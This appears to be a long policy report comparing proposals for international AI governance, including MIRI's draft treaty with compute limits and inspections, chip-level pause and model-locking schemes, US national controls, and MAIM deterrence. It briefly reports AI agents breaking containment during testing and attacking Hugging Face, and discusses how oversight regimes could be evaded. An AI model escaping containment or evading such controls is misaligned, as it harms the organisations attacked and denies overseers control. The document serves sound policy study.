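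The Financial Stability Board is a working example of an international body whose findings lead to national action. It publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. As Wilkinson and colleagues describe, banks that score high enough on a set scale automatically face closer supervision and must hold more capital. National regulators enforce these requirements under their own law. The arrangement works well for banking because regulators already had power over banks and already collected the figures. An AI board would have to work in days, using test results that a developer or its government might contest.

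Canadian officials have also described powers that the Financial Stability Board does not have. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, wrote that Solomon's board would regulate the testing and release of models. That would make it closer to a licensing authority than to a body that issues recommendations. On 3 December, days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, Solomon said that a board had become more urgent. He did not directly answer reporters who asked whether anyone would set it up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

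### The scientists' letter and LeCun's objection

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for a different sort of body, one focused on containment. Containment means keeping a model inside the environment where its developer is testing it. The body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a register of failures, which it would eventually make public. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the scientists also wanted developers to keep new frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told BetaKit that the scientists were worried about models breaking containment during testing. OpenAI's agents had done so in July, when they attacked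 Hugging Face.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and are not evidence that AI threatens human existence. He may well be right about the incidents, because a test environment that lets an agent reach the internet is badly built, and its owner can rebuild it.

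LeCun's diagnosis could by itself justify the scientists' letter. Engineers in other fields, such as aviation, deal with failures through common standards and shared accident records, and most of that work has nothing to do with human extinction. His objection is more damaging to the case for a body that declares emergencies, because governments don't need to meet about a sandbox fault that a company can fix itself within days. Such a body would have to be able to distinguish a repairable fault from a danger that will outlast the repair, such as a stolen or published model.

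Others think existing law is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters four days before the letter appeared that the EU's AI Act could deal with rogue AI systems. But the Act binds companies that do business in the EU, so it would probably not cover a failure in a laboratory that serves only customers elsewhere.

The letter would do little about the test case, because the company in A published its model deliberately, so there would be no containment failure to register.

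### Preparing before a crisis

In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues doubted that states would build strong institutions in calm conditions. The United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential weights and training methods. A serious AI crisis might weaken both objections for a while. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore advise governments to start the slow work of preparing now. They call this approach "second-best" because it assumes that political efforts at prevention have failed.

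They recommend drafting treaty texts in advance. Negotiators would fix the purpose, main duties and method of enforcement, and write the rest as separate parts that they could combine to suit the crisis. Their example is an American-led draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of gases used in refrigeration. It was ready years before governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The example supports having a draft ready, but no sudden disaster prompted the Kigali Amendment. It also amended a treaty that nearly every country had already joined, while an AI draft would have no such treaty to build on.

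Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to give AI security institutes formal crisis duties and the money to carry them out, and to let the international network of institutes host joint expert teams, much as health agencies send specialists to an outbreak. Each government would also pass emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs, allowing it to demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions, subject to the courts. An international finding would be more useful to a country with these powers because its ministers could act on it the same day.

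### What two past crises show

Wilkinson and colleagues claim that crises produce lasting agreements when capable institutions already exist. Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values. Central banks and finance ministries had the staff, legal powers and contacts to act together within weeks. Governments then turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III capital rules for banks, and both the board and the rules are still in place.

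The contrasting case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. British hospitals cancelled appointments and operations, and the attack cost about $8 billion worldwide. Britain's recently founded National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the national response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber crises. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the attack produced "minimal international governance" because no international institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

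The contrast fits their claim, but the two crises differed in other ways. The financial crisis hit every major economy at once and caused far larger losses. An independent researcher stopped WannaCry on the first evening by registering a domain name, and Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw two months earlier. Governments might have done little about it even if a world cyber agency had existed. Wilkinson and colleagues partly allow for this, since their conditions for success include shared harm, a clear cause and concentrated authority as well as existing institutions. There are too few cases to tell which condition made the difference.

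COVID-19, their third case, is a problem for supporters of an emergency body. The World Health Organization used its formal power to declare an emergency in January 2020, but governments did not coordinate their responses. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this partly to the organisation's lack of enforcement powers. The institution in the Call would also have no enforcement powers.

The financial example favours leaving the power to act with states. Basel III is not a treaty, and countries apply it through their own laws, so a lasting arrangement need not be legally binding. The example also shows that rich countries tend to write the rules. They dominated the institutions that drafted the reforms, so poorer countries had little say, even though they also suffered from the crisis. A technology stability board that began in the G7 would have the same defect. If C and D were not members,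 they would be asked to take down a model based on the finding of a body they could not join.

A larger difficulty is that all these crises began with visible harm. No institution had to persuade finance ministers that banks were failing. The clause in the Call would apply to a model that had crossed a capability threshold but might not have hurt anyone, and past crises offer little evidence that governments would make sacrifices because of a test result. They support building an institution before a disaster so that it can organise the response afterwards, but give much weaker support for expecting it to prevent the disaster.

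### The test case with a standing body

Suppose all four countries have joined a body of the kind described in the Call, and that one of its thresholds is serious help with attacks on critical infrastructure. B submits its result on Thursday evening. Because the weights are public, the body's testers can download the model and repeat the test without A's permission, and B does not have to circulate a guide to attacking power grids.

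Outside testers could not count on getting access to a model that stays on its developer's servers. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA. An international body would face the same risk of refusal. It could most easily reach a finding about open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw.

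A argues that older models give the same help. If the threshold is a fixed level of ability, the new model can still meet it even if A is right, but the members will ask why the body never declared an emergency over the older models. If the threshold is the danger a model adds beyond existing ones, the testers must also run the older models, which could take another week.

Suppose the level is fixed and the testers confirm B's result on Monday, a week after the release. The members meet on Wednesday. On Thursday, D accepts the finding, warns its grid operators, and orders the files removed from its servers. It would probably have done neither on B's word alone. C's minister, who acted on the first Friday, can now answer critics at home. A's company may stop offering the file out of embarrassment, though it has no obligation to. By Thursday the model has been available for ten days, long enough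 for anyone who wanted a copy to make one.

C could not easily have checked B's claim on its own. If the testers had failed to reproduce B's result, C could have lifted its restrictions within days, and its researchers would have had their model back.

The arrangement still depends on D's cooperation. If D had listened on Wednesday but kept hosting the model, the other members could only have complained or called another meeting.

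## The case for a treaty that binds states to act

Country D could keep hosting the model because it had promised only to attend a meeting. Supporters of a binding treaty want states to give up that freedom in advance. By the time D's ministers have to choose, copies of the model are already abroad, and companies that use it will lobby to keep it. D might accept a limit more readily years earlier, when nobody knows whose model will be the first to exceed it. States could also agree then on what will happen to a violator.

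The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think it could plausibly cause human extinction and want to postpone it until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The draft therefore addresses a much greater danger than a model that helps people attack power grids, and some of its penalties would be hard to justify for a smaller one.

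MIRI's researchers think no country can achieve this alone. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Computation as a trigger

Testers can measure a dangerous ability only in a model that already exists, so states that want to stop a model before its release, or before its training ends, need a trigger that inspectors can observe earlier. Most proposals use the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training adjusts a model's weights over and over, and each adjustment takes a huge number of these steps.

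Sixteen H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, on the fairly optimistic assumptions of MIRI's researchers, and would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Finishing the larger run in a month would take nearly 400 chips. Inspectors have something to look for because frontier developers use many thousands of chips, which consume a lot of electricity and come from very few factories.

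The link between computation and danger is indirect. Models generally become more capable as developers use more computation, but this is only an observed pattern. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and concluded that a compute threshold works best as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine. The thresholds in the international proposals it reviewed ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.

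This range reflects how little is known about where danger begins. MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low limit because they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low.

### Limits and inspections in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft divides training runs into three bands.

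- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states must prohibit training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval before it starts and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

Developers could also further train models that predate the agreement, but only with up to 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP.

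For a run in the middle band, the developer's government would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. If monitoring then revealed worrying abilities, the treaty's technical body could order a pause.

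The draft also treats any unauthorised run that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended. Governments would have less to argue about than A and B did over their test result, but they could still dispute whether several small runs were really one large one.

States would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s into declared facilities, so that the limits could be enforced. Owners could keep the chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would check compliance with cameras, power measurements and visits. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also track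 new chips from the factory, and states would normally refuse to sell them to non-members.

States would also have to restrict research into more efficient ways of training general-purpose models. Otherwise, developers could keep improving their models without using more computation.

### Who can find and punish a violation

The treaty's Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. A separate technical body would set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Its director-general could tighten the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

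A state that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The suspected state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Council could then order an inspection, with access within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, states would have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before taking Protective Actions.

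Because the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A reverse vote, like those in some arms-control agreements, might prevent this. However, any member with "credible evidence" of a serious violation could take Protective Actions without the Council's permission, and the Council would review them afterwards. A single government could therefore decide that a violation had occurred, then authorise and carry out the most dangerous measures in response.

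Members would have to stop prohibited training at home, declare their chips and admit inspectors. Their duties towards a violator would be looser. They would have to assist reasonable measures or at least not impede them, but the Council could only recommend force, much as a defence pact may leave each ally to choose how it helps. The Council could also amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, so D might be bound by changes that only Washington and Beijing had accepted.

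MIRI's researchers acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such terms. They sketch a gradual path, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend as a plan. The two powers would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would next add secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and advance notice of large training runs. After that, they would test inspection methods on each other while negotiating the full treaty. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would fit the second stage.

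### Pauses by testers and by chips

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a more permissive arrangement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in March 2025. Developers could train models of any size as long as AI security institutes were convinced the risk was acceptable. The institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it, including during training. They could also demand a safety case from the developer.

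Under this treaty the institutes would make the determination. Scholefield and colleagues' summary gives the institutes authority to pause development, but their detailed provisions make states responsible for enforcing a pause. The simplest way to reconcile the two is to read them as saying that the institutes' finding would authorise the pause without a further vote, and the developer's government would carry it out. A government with no legal power over the developer would then be unable to order it to pause.

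Unlike MIRI's draft, this approach would let safe models go ahead whatever their size, but it depends entirely on tests that the testers themselves don't fully trust. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer difficult questions about biology but be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

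For security reasons, an institute might get full access only to models from its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. In the test case, A's institute would examine the model before release, and B's would see only the conclusion. Scholefield and colleagues give no rule for settling a disagreement between institutes.

A third proposal would have the chips carry out the pause. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, June 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button". In one version, each chip would come with a licence for a fixed number of operations, count them as it ran, and slow down or stop once it had used them up. An authority could then pause training by declining to renew the licences. The paper leaves open whether that authority would be a national regulator or an international body, which is probably the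 question governments would fight over most.

Chip makers could introduce a basic version through a software update within about a year, but a well-resourced state might tamper with it or forge licences. Tamper-resistant hardware would take several years to develop. Even then, a developer might evade the limit by splitting one large run into many small ones.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also discuss model locking, which bears more directly on a dangerous release. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could run the model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. A company could not publish usable weights without permission, and a thief could not run stolen ones on an ordinary computer. Several governments could each hold part of the key, so none could approve a release alone. The technology might need one to five years of research, and it would not stop the developer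 from misusing the model on its own machines.

### How a state would leave

States will hesitate to sign a treaty they cannot leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. The treaties mainly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

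Such conditions are hard to write for AI partly because states may agree on a limit for different reasons. One government might fear losing control of AI systems, another a breakdown of nuclear deterrence, and a third engineered pandemics or mass unemployment. A safety breakthrough that satisfied the first might not address the third's fears. Companies would also have an incentive to meet whatever condition the treaty set, whether or not the danger had passed.

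Finke recommends that the limits first apply for a fixed period. Members would set up a new organisation at the start, and at the end of the period it would specify the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. A fixed period is easy to verify, but developers who expected the limits to end might spend the time preparing to rush ahead once they did, and interested parties would know exactly when to lobby.

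A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this figure by imagining a non-member that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free of the limit by the time the non-member's data centre was ready.

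Finke's clause would protect the state that leaves, but MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal to protect everyone else. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and the equipment for making more, and it could still face Protective Actions after it had left. Finke warns that a treaty that leaves states too little freedom makes violations more likely. Under MIRI's terms, a government that had changed its mind would have an obvious reason to cheat secretly, because leaving openly would mean losing its AI industry.

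### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection is that states would hide their projects. MIRI's researchers reply that a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to conceal because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they think finding groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. To find these smaller sites, they rely on sales records, interviews with AI researchers, and whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum. This is a good answer for projects on the scale of today's frontier models but a less convincing one for small projects, so the strength of the objection depends heavily on how much a small project could achieve.

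Developers might also build dangerous models without exceeding the limit. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. Sixteen H100s, the most that an owner could keep outside a declared facility, could perform that much computation in nine days.

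They reply that the technical body could lower the limits and that the ban on research would slow improvement in methods. They call such a ban "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. The ban might well work on large companies, whose staff mostly want to obey the law and keep their jobs. But a few people with ordinary computers could keep working in secret, and one good idea can matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. Better methods could also weaken the inspections. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models over connections about a hundred times slower than developers previously needed, so slow connections are a doubtful safeguard.

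States that stay outside the treaty are another problem. MIRI's researchers expect most countries to join if the United States and China lead, because members could buy AI chips and non-members generally could not. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. While production remains this concentrated, a refusal to sell would hurt non-members. But China is already building its own supply chain, and if more countries did the same, members would lose some of this leverage.

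The most serious objection is that enforcement could start a war. MIRI's researchers reply that force would be a last resort, and that writing the rules down in advance would make miscalculation and abuse less likely. A state that attacked a data centre would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified action.

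Those rules would help if the target were a member that accepted them. A non-member would have promised nothing, and if it had nuclear weapons, attacking its data centres could be more dangerous than the model it was training. The draft justifies early strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to when "an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would dispute that a training run qualifies. MIRI's researchers list the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 among their precedents, but caution that precedents show only that states can take such measures, not that the measures succeed. Governments can threaten one another's data centres without any treaty, so the treaty should be compared with a world in which they do so without agreed rules.

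### The test case under MIRI's draft

Suppose the draft had been in force in all four countries before the company in A began work. If the planned training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, A would have had to forbid it. The company would then have had no model to publish on Monday, and B, C and D would have had nothing to decide on Thursday. MIRI's researchers want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

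If the run fell between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would have read the code and data before it began, even though A is neither the United States nor China. They might have noticed a large collection of material on attacking power grids, but they might also have missed the danger, because the ability could have emerged from ordinary programming data. The technical body could have asked for copies of the model during training, tested them and ordered a pause. If it had found nothing, the company could have finished the model, and the draft has no general rule against publishing the weights of a legally trained model.

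Suppose the treaty came into force a month after the release. MIRI's researchers concede that states cannot feasibly stop people from using open weights already in circulation. The draft would limit further training of the model to 10²³ FLOP, which would prevent large improvements, but removing the model's safeguards would take only a tiny fraction of that compute. The draft contains no procedure for taking the files off servers in C and D. Someone with a copy and fewer than sixteen chips could keep running the model, and inspectors would have no reason to visit.

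## The case against joint authority

MIRI's draft would send American and Chinese inspectors into data centres around the world. The Trump administration opposes even much weaker forms of international authority over AI and wants national governments to keep control. Critics also make two other arguments, each independent of the rest. Some researchers expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever states agree, and would rather put the effort into defences. A few strategists think the great powers will restrain one another by threatening sabotage, without any agreement.

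### Keeping control in national hands

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said hold back progress. The objection to centralised control does not depend on dismissing existential risk, since someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously might still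 fear a world body that decides who may build AI.

A year later Kratsios put more weight on what the United States had done at home. He told the Council on 23 September 2026 that his government had acted to keep frontier AI advancing safely, so rapid progress was no reason for "new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He said Americans' own representatives would regulate on their behalf, and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people" (Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026)). His argument is about accountability, because American voters could not remove the director of a world AI agency the way they can remove a Congress that regulates AI badly.

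Trump had been less measured the day before, when he compared warnings about AI to warnings about global warming, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he refused to "stifle growth" in AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, but promised that the Department of Justice would watch it closely.

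The administration accepts some cooperation. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), a State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", and the incident channel with China fits that description. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that Kratsios was also willing to share best practices. The United States mainly objects to letting an international body make decisions that bind it.

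### How a rival could misuse a joint trigger

According to Nextgov, the White House does not want to give transnational organisations authority over standards that Russia and China could shape. A joint trigger would add to this worry because whoever can set it off can cause a delay.

Suppose a treaty suspends a model's release for 60 days whenever any member's testers report a dangerous ability. A week before an American company plans to release a model, a Chinese institute reports that the model can help attack water systems. The company disputes this, other testers spend two months checking, and the institute concedes that its test was faulty. Nobody has broken the treaty, but if the nearest Chinese company is six months behind, as MIRI's researchers estimate, the American company has lost a third of its head start in the market. It may also have had to show foreign testers how its model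 works.

China could likewise fear that a body under American influence might decide that open weights were the main danger. That would suit the leading American companies, which mostly sell access to closed models, whereas several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. At the September meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and called for support for open-source AI, according to dpa-AFX.

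No AI agreement with such a trigger exists, so there is no record of anyone abusing one. How easily a rival could abuse it would depend on the rules. In the example, one government's unverified claim stopped the release automatically. A rule requiring testers from several countries to reproduce the result first would be slower but harder to misuse. The risk of abuse is therefore a strong objection to automatic suspension, but a much weaker one to a body that only publishes findings.

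### The American alternative

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that shows how national control might work. Newsday (2026) reported that he had postponed signing a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. An earlier draft would have asked companies for 90 days of early access to their models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The signed version asks for no more than 30 days.

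*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government systems, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

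A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners". These partners would normally receive the model before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare.

The United States has given one official the power to determine that a model has crossed a capability threshold. But companies take part voluntarily, and the order forbids using this section of it to create any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. If the NSA found a severe danger on day 29, it could try to persuade the company to wait, but the order gives it no power to require a delay.

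Other governments would also struggle to use the findings, since the tests are classified. Even Americans could not read the voluntary framework that supports the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked Trump to publish it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a detailed benchmark for cyberattacks would help attackers, but the reason for keeping the rules for taking part secret is less clear.

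On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length.

- They will monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not break into other systems.
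- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will check it too.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company chooses its own auditor, and the Accord prescribes no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The signatories acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

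These controls could prevent some dangerous releases, because a board that hears from an outside auditor may be slower to approve one. They could also work before a model leaves the company, when it is easiest to stop. But a company can judge a model safe enough and release it over the auditor's objections, and the four layers include no duty to warn a foreign government.

### Why national control may not be enough

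The heads of two companies that signed the Accord wanted more than national rules. Six days before the White House meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common ways to measure capabilities and secure channels for sharing threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Companies may prefer one set of rules to dozens for commercial reasons, but these requests at least show that joint standards need not be imposed on American industry by rivals.

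Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. This is most awkward for the American position if the dangerous model is foreign. Even if Congress passed an excellent law on testing and every American company obeyed it, a company in another country could still publish a model that helps criminals attack American hospitals. The United States would then want that country to act quickly, after spending years arguing that nobody may tell a sovereign government what to do about AI. Axios (2025) similarly warned after the 2025 UN meetings that the United States might stand outside any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters.

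Kratsios could answer that Washington would use diplomacy, trade pressure or sanctions, which don't require a new institution. That might work against a small country but would be less likely to work against China, and it would be slow.

States also have an option between national control and international authority. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from a Geneva security policy centre, describes the June order as a template that other governments could adapt. It suggests that states share a few instruments, each applying them under its own law, including a compute threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, testing before deployment, and a 72-hour limit for reporting serious incidents. This would meet most of the American objections, although a government could still ignore a threshold that its own companies had crossed.

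### Preparing for dangerous abilities to spread

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, doubts that any authority can contain dangerous abilities for long. In her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that the first model with a given ability is expensive to build but later ones quickly become cheaper. A government trying to keep the ability rare would have to control more and more people with less and less computing power, until its controls became intolerably intrusive.

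MIRI's researchers cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continues, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years and just over $1 million in four, even if chips became no cheaper. MIRI concludes that states should lower their limits and restrict research, while Toner draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence.

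She proposes that governments prepare during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During the buffer, only a few companies have the ability, and governments can see what is coming. If a model can find software flaws much faster than people can, defenders should use it to find and repair those flaws first. If a model starts to make biological weapons easier to build, governments should improve how they detect outbreaks and make sure that companies selling synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences.

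Slowing the spread would still be useful on this view, because it would lengthen the buffer. Toner's argument is therefore compatible with a short delay before a company publishes a model's weights, but much harder to reconcile with a treaty that promises to keep an ability out of the world for decades.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adapt slowly even when the technology improves fast. They also think a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A supplier and a fraudster could both ask for the same polite email to a company's accounts department. The department can defend itself by confirming payments by telephone, wherever the email came from.

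Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that containment would concentrate power. If governments allowed only a handful of companies to build advanced models, power would lie with those companies and their regulators, and society would depend on their never making a mistake. One theft could release an ability that outsiders had not prepared for, because they had been unable to study it.

They call their alternative resilience. It includes:

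- early warning systems and duties to report harmful events
- legal protection for whistleblowers and for researchers who test models
- more technical expertise in government
- help for defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI quickly
- competition among developers, including through open models, and several regulators rather than one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour international cooperation, so they are closer to the Paris signatories than to Trump. They object to concentrating control rather than to governments working together.

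Their expectation of slow change is the most contested part of the argument. In November 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with researchers who expect much faster progress. Both sides agreed that governments should build the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing, and that it would be dangerous for a company's models to rapidly improve themselves in secret. They also agreed that the world would not stay normal if strong artificial general intelligence arrived soon, so resilience is a less complete answer to the systems that most worry MIRI.

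The US Treasury's work with large banks after Mythos appeared fits Toner's approach, as does the June order. The order set up a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software flaws and distribute repairs, and asked agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. But a rural hospital may have no security engineers, unlike a large bank, which has hundreds.

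Defence can also be much slower than attack. Although a software company may write a repair in a day, a country needs longer to replace its grid equipment or vaccinate its population. Toner's buffer is useful only if it lasts longer than these preparations. Bengio and colleagues put the overall gap between closed and open models at less than a year, and a company could eliminate it by publishing the weights of the first model with a new ability. This gives supporters of joint authority their best reply, which is that even if states cannot stop an ability from spreading, an agreement to delay the release of weights by six months could give every country, including those with few engineers, six more months to prepare.

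### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would stop one another from seizing control through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

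Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. If it succeeds and keeps control of the system, it might gain weapons that leave China defenceless. If it loses control, the system might endanger everyone. China would have a strong reason to prevent either outcome, and would sabotage the project before it was finished. The United States would do the same to a Chinese project. Each government knows this, so neither makes an all-out attempt.

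Under MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe increasingly severe actions that a state could take against an AI project without anyone's permission. The state would begin by spying on the project. It could then sabotage it covertly, for example by having an insider corrupt a training run. After that, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and then physical strikes. MIRI's draft also allows sabotage and military strikes, but under treaty rules.

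The threat is supposed to be credible because frontier AI projects are easy to damage. A large data centre needs an enormous, steady supply of electricity, elaborate cooling, and thousands of staff and contractors, any of whom might be spies. Hiding or fully protecting all this would be very expensive, while disabling part of it could be fairly cheap. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the relationship between the United States and China, and would make it more stable by having governments explain their ladders of escalation, build data centres away from cities, and give rivals some view of what happens inside them.

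Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND soon questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). One difference is that under mutual assured destruction a government retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it must attack first, based on an estimate of what its rival is about to achieve.

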